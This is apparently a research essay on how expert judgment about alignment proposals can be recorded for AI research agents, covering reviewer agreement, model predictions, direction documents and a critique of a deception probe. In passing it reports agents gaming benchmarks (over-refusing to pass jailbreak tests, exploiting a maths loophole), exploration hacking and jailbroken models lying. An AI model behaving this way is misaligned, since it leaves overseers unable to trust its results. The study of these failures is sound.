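The procedure borrows from methods that other fields use to collect expert forecasts. The oldest is the Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963. In it, experts give estimates over several rounds and receive feedback in between. A more recent version is the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a study of natural resource management, each expert gave a best estimate with upper and lower limits, the group discussed the combined results, and each expert then revised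 privately. The final answer was the average of the revised estimates.

IDEA does not ask the group to reach a consensus. In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, participants scored anonymously in both rounds so that peer pressure would not distort their scores. Two researchers discussing their disagreements face to face can hardly keep their scores anonymous. TASTE has no aggregation step, because each label is one researcher's revised opinion.

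Some evidence suggests that structured discussion makes experts' judgments more accurate as well as more alike. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports that groups using IDEA have made accurate predictions about which research findings would replicate. Their accuracy can be measured because a replication eventually succeeds or fails, but nobody can yet measure the accuracy of judgments about the 135 proposals this way.

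Ordinary panel discussion has a worse record. *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* summarises earlier studies in which discussion increased agreement within each group of reviewers but did not improve, and often reduced, agreement between groups discussing the same submission. The overall drop from 53% to 49% in TASTE fits this pattern. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* cites similar findings for research grants, although reviewers in the European scheme it analysed agreed closely even before they met. So a laboratory that records the conclusions its experts reach through discussion may be recording views particular to that group.

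### From agreement to accuracy

Agreement rates look low partly because two people can both be fairly good judges and still differ often. Suppose that every pair of proposals has one right answer, that two researchers each pick it with probability *p*, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

where *A* is the agreement rate. Solving for *p* gives

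$$p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

An agreement rate of 77% then implies that each researcher is right about 87% of the time. Out of 100 pairs, both would be right on about 76, both wrong on one or two, and they would disagree on the rest. The 53% agreement before discussion implies an accuracy of about 62%, so researchers can have some skill even when they agree at close to the chance rate.

The 87% figure depends on our assumption that experts do better than chance. The equation has a second solution, in which *p* is 13%, because two researchers who each preferred the worse proposal 87% of the time would agree as often as two who each preferred the better one 87% of the time.

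It is also doubtful that the ten researchers' judgments were independent, because they came from two overlapping communities and had probably read many of the same papers. Suppose they all followed a shared fashion, such as a liking for a popular technique, on 54% of pairs and each chose at random on the other 46%. Any two of them would agree on the 54% and on about half of the rest, which again makes 77%, even if the fashion were wrong every time.

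The two judges also aren't equally reliable. The researcher who supplies the label has been screened for confidence, while the people checking it may have been unsure. If the first is right 95% of the time, 77% agreement implies that the others are right only 80% of the time.

The most basic assumption is that a right answer exists. If two researchers want different things from a research programme, both can be right by their own standards, and *p* does not measure anything.

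### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used Fable 5, an Anthropic model, to summarise 129 disagreements and sort them by main cause. Fable 5 also generated the categories, so the share of disagreements in each is rough.

More careful writing and reading would have prevented about 28% of the disagreements. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 5% they were unsure how far the proposal should answer the question. Another 9% arose because one researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work. A direction document could deal with most of these cases by stating the question clearly and listing what people have already tried.

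In 23% of cases, the researchers disagreed about an empirical question, such as whether a technique would generalise or how future AI systems would behave. These questions have answers, though they may not be known for years. A document can record one side's expectation and the reasons for it, and agents can sometimes run the experiment that would settle the question. Baig and colleagues suggest asking researchers to judge only proposals in their own narrow area, where their expectations should be better informed.

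A further 21% came from differing values. The researchers gave different weight to importance, tractability and novelty, or combined them differently into an overall preference. In one case, two researchers ranked proposals about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety training. One researcher's top choice was a plan to check directly whether jailbreaks leave detectable traces, because it was the simplest step and later work could build on it. Her partner thought the plan only did what the question asked. He preferred a different proposal and cited research in which jailbroken models sometimes lie. After talking it over, they still disagreed and left their rankings almost unchanged.

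These two researchers might still have disagreed if they had seen more evidence. A laboratory that wants agents to rank such proposals has to either choose which researcher's weights the agents use or have them give both rankings. Fable 5 attributed the remaining 19% of disagreements to other causes.

The two reviewers of the deception test described earlier could be in either position. If one of them expects the test to fail on deceptive cases the team did not construct, trying it on such cases could change a reviewer's mind. If both expect the same failure rate but disagree about how much risk is tolerable before a release, the trial will not settle their disagreement, and someone with the authority to set the standard has to write it down.

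### A comparison with peer review

Agreement is also low in machine learning more broadly. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, sent a tenth of the submissions to two committees without telling the committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees reached different decisions on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Each committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

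The committees therefore agreed on 77% of papers, the same figure as for TASTE, but they would have agreed more often by chance. Because committees reject most papers, two committees accepting papers at random at the NeurIPS rate would still have agreed on about 65%, while chance agreement on the TASTE pairs is 50%. The real committees were about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement, and agreement on the final TASTE pairs was slightly more than halfway. But Baig and colleagues selected those pairs for confident, clear-cut preferences, while the organisers of NeurIPS chose papers at random. On unfiltered pairs, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, only 6% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

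A committee ought to do better than one person with ten minutes and a short proposal, because it has several reviewers, a chair and a complete paper with results. Agreement between individual reviewers is lower. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) estimated from reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences that independent reviewers agree on how to rank a pair of papers 61% of the time.

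Ideas seem to be harder to judge than finished work. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) split each idea's reviewers in half and measured how well the two halves agreed on which ideas ranked near the top and which near the bottom. Agreement was 56.1%, compared with 66.0% for papers in the NeurIPS experiment and 71.9% for language-model papers at ICLR 2024, another machine learning conference. The reviewers had detailed explanations of every criterion, so better instructions alone may not close the gap. This matters for choosing research directions because agents need guidance on which experiments to run before the results exist.

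The NeurIPS organisers also found that it is easier to weed out weak papers than to pick the best. One committee chose 29 papers for talks or special mention and the other chose 25, with only three in common. This suggests that, for agents that produce hundreds of proposals, recorded judgment may be more dependable for discarding bad directions than for ranking good ones. However, NeurIPS papers are not alignment proposals, and the committees also considered which papers would interest a broad audience when choosing talks.

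Beygelzimer and colleagues showed each committee's chairs what the other committee had decided. In 48% of responses, the chairs called the paper a borderline case on which the committees had no real disagreement. In another 45% they stood by their own decision, and in only 7% they thought the other committee was right. On 24 papers, the committees were each unanimous but reached opposite decisions. In a parallel survey, even co-authors ranking their joint papers disagreed with each other about a third of the time.

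*Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used the public reviews from this experiment to examine whether agreement is a sign of correctness. A language model split the reviews of 298 papers into separate claims. Only about a third of the claims made by one committee's reviewers also appeared in the other committee's reviews. For 101 of the papers, a language model also checked the criticisms against the text. It found that the published paper contradicted 18% of the concrete criticisms, such as a complaint that a citation was missing when the paper included it.

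Criticisms made by both committees fared no better in this check than criticisms made by only one. The rates at which the text confirmed or contradicted the two groups differed by less than one percentage point. The chairs nevertheless relied heavily on consensus. Their decision notes included 57% of the issues that three or more reviewers had raised but only 6% of those that a single reviewer had raised. Whether an issue was correct made no detectable difference to whether it was included.

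The check has a serious weakness, because Liu and colleagues had only the final versions of the papers. Some authors will have added a missing citation after a reviewer complained, which makes a fair criticism look false. The text of a paper also can't show whether its question was worth asking. Still, the result is a reason not to assume a criticism is sound just because several experts made it.

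A shared document can also produce agreement by itself. Liu and colleagues turned old reviews into a checklist of common problems and gave it to people ranking papers. In a trial with 20 participants, the checklist cut the average squared error of the rankings, measured against the original NeurIPS order, from 0.48 to 0.22. With a checklist, the problems found depend less on who reviews the paper, but everyone who uses it may overlook whatever it leaves out. A direction document that thousands of agents read would have the same effect on a larger scale.

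Researchers may know more about one another's opinions than their choices between proposals suggest. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that alignment researchers very accurately predicted which research directions the field as a whole considered promising. A good observer could therefore write down the field's overall view even where its members disagree. In *Expert Survey*, 53 experts rated 105 areas of AI safety and security research, and they placed early warning and monitoring of risks near the top. An agent could use these ratings to choose monitoring as an area, but it would still need another way to choose between two monitoring experiments.

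### How well models predict the researchers

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models released between October 2025 and July 2026. They gave each model two proposals, the scoring instructions the researchers had used, and a description of the researchers as a group. They then asked for the probability that a particular researcher, identified only by a number, had scored the first proposal higher. They averaged the answers over both orders of the proposals, and over versions with and without the questions that had prompted the proposals.

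Fable 5 did best with 60%, followed by Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot with 59% and Grok 4.5 from xAI with 58%. Opus 5, a later Anthropic model, scored 51%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI scored 48%. Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google came last with 41%. The margin of error for each model is about 10 points. If all 19 models had been guessing independently, at least one would have reached 60% about half the time.

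Two further results make it less likely that Fable 5's score was due to luck. Its score rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning setting to 60% at the highest, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. Without the four most repeated proposals, it scored 62%. But the ranking of the models depends on what they are asked. When Baig and colleagues asked for each model's own opinion instead of a prediction, Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, both rose to 62%, while Fable 5 stayed at 60%.

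A model could score higher than the 77% that Baig and colleagues call expert human performance. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation, about 13% of the gold labels are wrong, so a model that always chose the better proposal would score 87%. Under the same assumptions, Fable 5's score of 60% means it chose the better proposal about 64% of the time.

Readers of Baig and colleagues' online summary objected that the human figure came from people who had discussed the proposals, while each model worked alone. One member of the team agreed that it would be fairer to say models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. He expected better scaffolding (software that organises how a model works through a task) to raise the scores, but he thought extra reasoning was a fairer counterpart to discussion than having models talk to each other. Another reader doubted that people could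 form a considered opinion in ten minutes per proposal, or that models could do so in a short burst of reasoning with no web search.

Some of the models' errors can be traced to the order of the proposals, which affected many models' answers. Swapping the proposals moved the most sensitive model's stated probability by 25 percentage points on average, though part of that was ordinary variation between runs. Models whose answers moved more also tended to score lower, even when their answers were averaged over both orders.

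A larger problem was that models gave too much weight to the question behind a proposal. The instructions said that every proposal answered its question well enough and that judges should focus on the idea's merits. When both proposals came from the same question, 42% of the models' written justifications still depended on which one answered it better, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Fable 5 judged 69% of different-question pairs correctly, but only 31% of same-question pairs. Hiding the question raised five leading models' average score on same-question pairs by 17 points, though there were only 18 such pairs. The models often failed to follow a plain written instruction, which is discouraging for anyone planning to guide agents with documents.

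The models also favoured different qualities from the researchers. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The models' preferences closely followed their views on importance (correlations of 0.56 to 0.83), but those views were only weakly correlated with the researchers' preferences (0.07 to 0.23). The models' views on novelty matched the researchers' preferences fairly well (0.36 to 0.51) but had almost no influence on the models' own choices. Since the models could apparently recognise the novelty that the researchers favoured, a sentence about it in the instructions might correct the mismatch more easily than a large set of examples.

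### Instructions and examples

Baig and colleagues also tested whether a written record of judgment improves a model's predictions. The record consisted of a rubric and a set of examples. The rubric was the scoring instructions that the researchers had used. The examples came from 30 of the 45 questions and included the full text of the proposals with the researchers' scores, rankings and comments. Models saw one part, both or neither, and then predicted the researchers' preferences on questions that the examples did not cover.

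| Model | Neither | Rubric | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 46% | 60% | 54% | 59% |
| Opus 4.8 | 40% | 55% | 49% | 53% |
| Opus 5 | 46% | 51% | 35% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 48% | 53% | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% | 65% | 66% |

The rubric helped all five models, though it helped GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 only slightly. Adding examples to the rubric raised those two models' scores by six or seven points, lowered Opus 5's by ten and made little difference to the others. One pair is worth about one percentage point, so most of these changes reflect only a handful of pairs. The improvement from the rubric is the most consistent pattern in the table, and a rubric takes far less expert time to produce than hundreds of scored and annotated proposals.

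The models' justifications suggest that the examples had so little effect because many models searched them for a researcher's habits, such as a fondness for certain techniques. One model described a researcher as a cautious scorer who usually gave a 3, marked down projects built on synthetic data and gave a 4 only rarely, for concrete security measurements. Because she had given a 2 to a proposal resembling one of the two being compared, the model slightly favoured the other, though it predicted that both would score near 3. Baig and colleagues consider this a flawed shortcut because it ignores whether the project would help make AI safer.

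But the task encouraged this shortcut, because the instructions told the model to predict one particular researcher's taste rather than use its own, and a person's habits help predict that person's scores. The examples were also noisy because they included preferences held with medium confidence, which matched the other researchers' preferences only 42% of the time after discussion. A model would have had to ignore many of these examples to learn a general standard from them.

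## Research direction documents

A direction document sets out which problems an agent should write proposals about and when it should give up on one, which a rubric for grading proposals does not cover. It describes the problem in enough detail that two agents reading it would work on the same thing, and it explains why the problem matters so that agents can handle cases the author did not foresee. For example, an agent that knows a deception test will inform release decisions has grounds to reject an alternative that takes fewer resources to run but works only on short answers.

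The document also records what has failed and under what conditions, because a method that failed on a small model may work on a larger one. Its success criteria describe the results that would persuade the author and the checks that would expose a false success. It also lists reasons to stop, such as reaching a spending limit or finding something that would make the direction pointless.

### What published agendas include

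The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes a research agenda for researchers who might apply to it for funding. One part, *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, covers seven problem areas in training models by reward. Each area has a problem summary, a paragraph on why it matters, example subproblems and suggested reading. Most subproblem lists separate established problems from questions on which AISI knows of no earlier work.

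One of the seven areas is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids giving its best answers during training to keep the training from changing it. AISI explains that this could undermine debate, because a debater might find the flaw in an argument and not point it out. One suggested experiment, which is about the closest the agenda comes to a success criterion, is to freeze one player and keep training its opponent. If the frozen player's reward barely falls, that is evidence against exploration hacking.

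Past failures come up only in passing. For example, AISI mentions that researchers have struggled to get positive results from debates of more than two turns, even with frontier models, but it doesn't say which attempts failed or what would improve the outlook. No area has separate success criteria or reasons to stop. Human applicants can judge for themselves when to give up, but agents would have to get that judgment from another source.

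The agenda is also a poor guide to priorities. AISI's alignment team finds it hard to identify the most critical problems, and thinks that researchers are drawn as a result to problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to test. It proposes organising the work around sketches of safety cases, which would show what claim each result is meant to support. AISI also acknowledges that its questions on debate and related methods are more detailed than those in other areas. An agent could easily take the added detail as a sign that these questions matter more.

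Anthropic compiled the list in *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* by asking members of its Alignment Science team to describe open problems they thought were important, then sorting the answers into categories. The list is not meant to be comprehensive, so agents should not assume that the team rejected a missing topic.

Research agents in experiments receive very different instructions. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude agents train small models to stop behaving badly in ten ways, such as deceiving users or inventing facts. Each agent started from a briefing that defined the failure as a specific behaviour, explained the scoring, and listed the benchmarks with the model's current scores. For one hallucination benchmark, the briefing gave a score of 0.577 and a one-line hint to have the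 model use only what the passage stated. It also warned of a hidden benchmark and set rules, such as a ban on training with a stronger model's answers.

| Part | AISI agenda | Briefing for Claude agents |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Summary and example subproblems | One specific behaviour to fix |
| Why it matters | A paragraph for each area | None |
| What has failed | Occasional mentions | Left to a literature survey and a forum that agents share |
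| Success criteria | None as a separate part | Benchmark scores, minimum capabilities and a hidden retest |
| Reasons to stop | None | 48 hours or a plateau, set outside the briefing |

Together, the two would make up most of a direction document. Neither has a proper account of failures, or a reason to stop other than running out of time or no longer making progress.

### Dead ends and when to reopen them

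Researchers usually publish what worked and leave out promising ideas that failed. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full account of Anthropic's April experiment, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out that research agents log every negative result by default, so other researchers and agents could search the logs to avoid repeating failures.

A bare list of failures would be risky, though, because the same bad score can have different causes. Wen and colleagues give the example of a training run that fails because its updates become too large. A program that uses only scores might abandon the whole direction, but an agent that reads the training log can correct the settings and try again.

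A useful entry should give the likely reason a method failed and what would justify trying it again, as two of their own failures show. Methods based on reinforcement learning, and on putting examples in the prompt, mostly failed in their experiment. They blame the limited abilities of the small models they used, so access to more capable models would be a reason to try again. They also tried one of the agents' best methods on a production model and gained half a point, which was within the noise. The method relied on the model's own preference between two answers, which was too weak to help. But they had only asked the model for an immediate choice of A or B. Letting it reason first might produce a stronger preference, and an agent could easily test this.

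An entry should also separate methods that failed from methods the author only expects to fail. Wen and colleagues report that their agents succeeded in many directions the researchers had expected to fail.

The example entry below is about debate. The problem of correlated juries comes from Africa's account of the work at Google DeepMind, but the experiment and all the numbers are invented.

> This project aims to find debate jurors whose mistakes are less alike, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes when they judge a debate. The laboratory wants to use debate to supervise models on questions that people cannot check, and a debater can learn to exploit a blind spot that the whole jury shares. Larger juries have failed, with nine jurors scoring only one point higher in accuracy than one. Those jurors were copies of one model with different instructions, and the correlation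 between any two jurors' errors stayed near 0.6. Larger juries are worth trying again if a trial on 300 questions finds a set of jurors with a correlation below 0.1. The project succeeds if nine jurors together beat the best single juror by at least five points on two question sets that no agent has used, against debaters trained to mislead them. It stops after 2,000 GPU-hours, or earlier if jurors from three separately trained model families still have a correlation above 0.5, because the shared mistakes would then probably come from the questions.

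The threshold of 0.1 comes from a standard formula. If the errors of any two jurors have correlation $\rho$, averaging *n* jurors removes as much random error as averaging this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Nine jurors are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones if the correlation between them is 0.6, and to five if it is 0.1. If the entry said only that large juries don't work, agents would avoid them even after someone had found less correlated jurors.

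Agents also have to find the right entry. Wen and colleagues tried three ways of sharing results among agents, and copying the whole record into each agent's workspace worked best. Keyword search worked less well because agents could find only what they already knew to look for. In the August study, Chen and colleagues removed parts of the system in runs where agents worked on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong. Without the shared forum, the best method closed 17.1% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 23.3%. In a separate comparison, removing the literature survey reduced the figure from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each condition was a single run, and both records mixed successes with failures, so this is only weak evidence for recording dead ends.

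### Writing projects and metrics in advance

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, argued in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025) that researchers should write down projects before agents can carry them out. Telling a capable system to "solve alignment" leaves the task badly underspecified, and people who have not thought beforehand about how to judge a plan will struggle to recognise a good one. Hobbhahn thinks a period of three months to three years may largely determine how AI turns out, which would leave little time to start this thinking once the agents arrive.

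As agents take over carrying out projects, researchers will spend more time defining them and evaluating results. Hobbhahn therefore suggests that researchers in fields where automation will have a strong effect should now spend a meaningful part of their time writing well-scoped proposals instead of carrying them out. This works best when many projects can run in parallel, and less well when each experiment depends on the result of the one before. He wants the head start even though he expects better models to overtake almost all such preparation.

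Hobbhahn also wants a large set of metrics ready in advance, because people will have to choose among thousands of proposals with little time to understand any of them. Agents may try to get good scores for bad work, so the metrics should be hard to game, and researchers should set aside time to study how an agent might game them anyway.

The August study supports him on metrics. Chen and colleagues let one team of agents optimise a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 11.9% on the other. In a larger test on jailbreaks, some methods scored high by making the model refuse almost everything. With one of them, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests,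 and the required minimum was 58%.

But researchers cannot foresee every loophole. In the April experiment, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak supervisor and told the strong model to choose that answer. Wen and colleagues predicted none of the tricks their agents used, and when the researchers closed one loophole, the agents found others. So someone has to keep revising the success criteria in a direction document after agents start using it.

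Metrics can also help agents decide when to stop. Chen and colleagues ran a separate behavioural audit in which one model tried to provoke bad behaviour from another, scored from 1 to 10 with lower scores being safer. For deception, the leaderboard winner did no better than a method from the middle of the leaderboard, scoring 5.7 against 5.4. For prompt injection, the middling method improved the score by 6.2 points and the winner by 6.6. They compared only four methods this way for each failure. If the pattern holds, though, agents that keep going until their benchmark scores level off waste much of their effort. A direction document could tell them to stop when the audit score no longer improves, but the agents could then game the audit too.

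### Which problems to hand over

Africa's five properties help predict how quickly AI will take over a task. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs*, an essay from a Redwood writing programme, offers five criteria for choosing which problems to give to agents.

The essay begins with how "epistemically cursed" a problem is, meaning how easily work on it can look like progress without being progress. Its example is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what happens inside a model. A few years ago, researchers could publish impressive results by explaining 40 to 60% of some behaviour, although the part that matters for safety may be in the last 1%. The work wasn't wrong, but large numbers of agents could produce far more of it without improving safety. A direction document could have reduced this problem by making an explanation of more than 99% of the behaviour a success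 criterion.

Under the next two criteria, a problem suits agents if many of them can work on it at once and if people can split it into short tasks, which agents will be able to do sooner than long ones. Problems that meet one criterion often meet the other, but not always. For example, many agents can build datasets in parallel even if each dataset takes a long time.

The remaining criteria are how directly the work contributes to aligning systems far more capable than people, and how easily AI laboratories can see its value. The essay includes the second because laboratories will probably control most of the agents. It suggests that a laboratory probably wouldn't devote all its agents to an obscure mathematical theory, even if that were the best path, so researchers should look for similar work that the laboratory would accept. Because this criterion is a concession to the laboratories'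 control of the agents, a direction document should keep it separate from the reasons a problem matters.

The criteria can conflict. The ten failures in the August study are easy to hand over to agents because they have benchmarks, and attempts run in parallel and take about half an hour of training each. But Chen and colleagues warn that some failures have no benchmark, either because they are new or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. These failures, they say, could become dangerous in more capable models. The deception test from earlier sections does badly on the essay's main criterion, because agents could keep raising the score on planted lies without getting better at catching real ones.

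### Assigned directions in the April experiment

The April experiment gives some evidence on how specific a direction should be. Agents had to train a strong model using only a weak model's supervision, and their score was the share of the gap recovered. Two researchers had recovered 23% after spending seven days tuning four earlier methods. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in another five days, for about $18,000.

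Wen and colleagues had given each of these nine agents a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or changing how much weight each training example received. A second team of nine agents got no directions. It made slower progress and finished with a lower score, almost three times the researchers' score, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

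The team without directions also soon settled on a few similar ideas, mostly ones in which a model trains on its own answers. To measure this, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of 11 families and calculated the entropy of the result,

$$H = -\sum_i q_i \log_2 q_i$$

where $q_i$ is the share of agents working in family *i*. Entropy is zero when all the agents work in one family and rises as they spread out. It fell quickly in the team without directions but not in the other team.

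The comparison involved only two teams, and agents within each team shared their findings, so it provides much less evidence than 18 independent trials would. No one compared directions chosen by experts with random ones, so the gain may have come entirely from spreading the agents out, rather than from expertise about where to send them. Wen and colleagues wonder whether agents need research taste or just diversity, at least if only results matter.

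More detailed guidance made results worse. In development runs, Wen and colleagues tried a fixed workflow in which agents proposed an idea, made a plan, wrote the code, ran a quick test, trained fully and analysed the result. Agents did better without the workflow because they first ran a small experiment to check the assumption behind an idea, whereas the fixed steps rushed them into full training. Having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance also led to much worse results. The ideas fell into a few families, and many that sounded principled did not work. Wen and colleagues did not validate these observations at full scale.

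Even so, these results favor direction documents that let agents choose their methods. That may hold only for tasks that can be graded by outcome, where a bad method soon produces a bad score. An agent designing a deception test gets no such feedback and may need more detailed guidance.

### Starting from a researcher's idea

The August study tested specific ideas from people. Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with at least one year of experience in technical AI safety (2.5 years on average), each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The researchers had up to eight hours for each idea and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Each idea was a full training recipe, with an objective, data sources and a procedure for generating the data.

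Teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the same seven failures. Each method's score was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap it closed on three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero if it left even one benchmark unimproved. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the human ideas closed 20%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because the researchers never saw a score or revised an idea, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

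For direction documents, the relevant comparison is between 30 new runs in which the agents' briefing included one researcher's idea in full and another 30 runs, on the same failures and models, in which the agents chose their own starting point. The briefing in the first set told agents to implement the idea faithfully, then improve on it, and to move to something else only if that clearly worked better after a fair trial. The two sets reached similar scores.

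Chen and colleagues also tried giving the five agents in a team five different human ideas for preventing jailbreaks. They ran seven such teams, seven in which all the agents shared one human idea, and seven with no human idea. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, though the difference was within the margin of error. Giving agents different ideas spread them out more at first, with an entropy of 1.9 bits compared with 1.5 for a shared idea, but this difference disappeared within about 20 attempts. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team had an entropy near 0.4 bits, out of a possible 3.

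The August result seems to contradict the April experiment, in which different directions helped a great deal. It comes from more teams, but other differences between the studies could explain the different results. The August agents used a newer model, could all read a survey of published methods before they started, and received detailed recipes instead of vague directions.

The human ideas may have made no difference partly because the agents would have found something similar anyway. For deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method both centered on training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as without it. The agents also followed the literature closely. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on a single published approach.

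Chen and colleagues conclude that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers, but their experiment supports a narrower claim. They note that it does not test whether human ideas help, because agents in both sets of runs read the same literature, which consists of human ideas. The tasks also had automatic scores, so an agent with a poor starting point could find out within the hour and change course.

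The guidance was also limited, because a researcher's idea gave the agents one way to attack a problem but no view on whether the problem mattered, what evidence should count or when to give up. People had already made those decisions for every run by choosing the ten failures, the benchmarks and the minimum capabilities. In Hobbhahn's terms, both sets of agents started with a well-scoped project and a good set of metrics. In the experiment, adding a suggested method to these made no measurable difference. To test a direction document, researchers would have to let agents choose among problems, with and without the document, and have experts judge the choices without knowing which agents had read it.

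A rule enforced throughout a run had a more lasting effect than a starting idea. In two further runs, a model with web search scored each proposal from 1 to 100 for how surprising it was, and agents could test only those above 60. The winning methods scored 64 and 66, compared with 39 and 42 in ordinary runs. On the benchmarks, they matched or beat the ordinary winners. In the behavioural audit, the novel method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. The rule therefore changed what the agents tried but did not reliably lead to better methods. A longer document has no filter to enforce its instructions, so it depends on agents obeying them. Later experiments test directly whether they do.

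### How much guidance an idea needs

A research lead with a specific idea in mind might want to know how much she has to write before an agent arrives at the same idea. *Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) measured something close to this with a version of Twenty Questions. A model tries to work out the main idea of a recent paper it has not seen. It asks multiple-choice questions and assigns a probability to each possible answer in advance. A second model, the guide, has a summary of the paper and picks the right answers.

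An answer that the first model considered likely tells it little, so it costs little. If the model gave the chosen answers probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the total cost in bits is

$$K = -\sum_t \log_2 p_t$$

plus a charge if the judge, a third model, does not reliably accept the final idea as a match. For example, if the model asks which field the paper belongs to and gives computer vision a probability of 0.30, learning that the answer is computer vision costs 1.74 bits.

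The number of bits, $K$, also gives a lower limit on the chance that the model would reach the idea alone. Without a guide, the model would pick each answer at random with the probabilities it had given, and its chance of picking the same answers as the guide would be $2^{-K}$. Two answers with probabilities of one half and one quarter take three bits, so the model would pick both unaided one time in eight.

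Wen, Ma and Liang tested five models on 87 popular deep-learning papers from May to September 2026. Fable 5.1 needed the fewest bits to reach a paper's idea, with a median of 69.9, and a combination of three models needed 55.8. Reaching an idea takes much less information than reproducing its description. GLM 5.3, an open model, needed a median of 102 bits to reach the idea but 1,147 to reproduce the summary word for word. A short, well-chosen note could therefore, in principle, lead an agent to a specific idea.

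Opus 5 averaged 72 bits on the papers where it succeeded. The research field and the type of contribution accounted for about 15 of those bits, and keywords, the particular concepts the idea depended on, accounted for almost 44. This suggests that the note should include such concepts, and that a direction as vague as those in the April experiment supplies only a small part of what an agent needs to reach a particular idea.

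The exact proportions depend heavily on the design. The model had to treat all 11 types of contribution as equally likely, so that answer always counted as 3.46 bits, however well the model could have guessed it. When the right keyword was not among the options, the guide could confirm its first two letters, and these spelling questions accounted for 45% of the bits used for keywords. A better way of asking questions would lower the totals, so they are upper limits on the guidance a model needs.

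The 70 bits correspond to a tiny chance of a model hitting on one particular idea alone. Many other ideas might be just as good, so models may still be able to find good ones without help. Wen, Ma and Liang note that their benchmark does not directly test whether a model can identify which ideas work. The guide in their experiment had a summary of the finished paper, while a research lead usually has to write a direction document before anyone knows which idea is right.

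## Worked critiques and standards of evidence

A direction document can define success in advance, but somebody still has to decide whether a particular result meets that standard. Researchers can record how they decide by writing a general rule, such as "test out of distribution", which means trying a method on cases unlike the ones its developers used. They can also write a worked critique of one result, naming an alternative explanation that is still open and an experiment that would rule it out.

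### One result under a rule and under a critique

This example returns to the deception test, which reads a model's internal activity and flags deceptive answers. Some of the details here are invented. The team built 100 trial cases from geography questions. In 50, the prompt told the model to lie and it did. In the other 50, the prompt gave no such instruction and the model answered truthfully. The test classified 95 cases correctly.

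An agent that has only the general rule might repeat the trial with 100 medical questions, again telling the model to lie in half of them. Suppose the test gets 94 right. The team never used medical questions, so the agent has followed the rule, and it reports that the test generalises. A reviewer might write this critique instead:

> Every deceptive case had a prompt telling the model to lie, and no honest case did, so the test may be detecting the instruction. The medical questions contain the same instruction, so they don't help. I would collect 50 cases in which the model lies without being told to, for example because it would lose a reward by answering truthfully. I would also collect 50 in which it answers truthfully despite being told to lie, and 50 honest mistakes, because so far every deceptive answer was false and every honest one was true. I would rely on the test if it got 90%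 of each group right and drop it if it missed more than half of the uninstructed lies.

The table shows why these cases are worth collecting. Each column lists the results a test would give if it detected only what is in the column's heading.

| Case | Deception | Instruction to lie | False answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to lie, lies | Flags | Flags | Flags |
| No instruction, answers truthfully | Passes | Passes | Passes |
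| No instruction, lies | Flags | Passes | Flags |
| Told to lie, answers truthfully | Passes | Flags | Passes |
| Honest mistake | Passes | Passes | Flags |

The geography and medical trials contain only the first two kinds of case, in which all three tests behave alike. How far a result should convince someone depends on how much more likely it is under one explanation than under a rival:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{result if the test detects deception})}{P(\text{result if the test detects the instruction})}$$

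Either test would flag an instructed lie about 95% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and a thousand more medical questions would not change it. If the test flags an uninstructed lie, the ratio might be 0.95 divided by 0.05, or 19, which makes that one case better evidence against the rival explanation than the whole medical trial.

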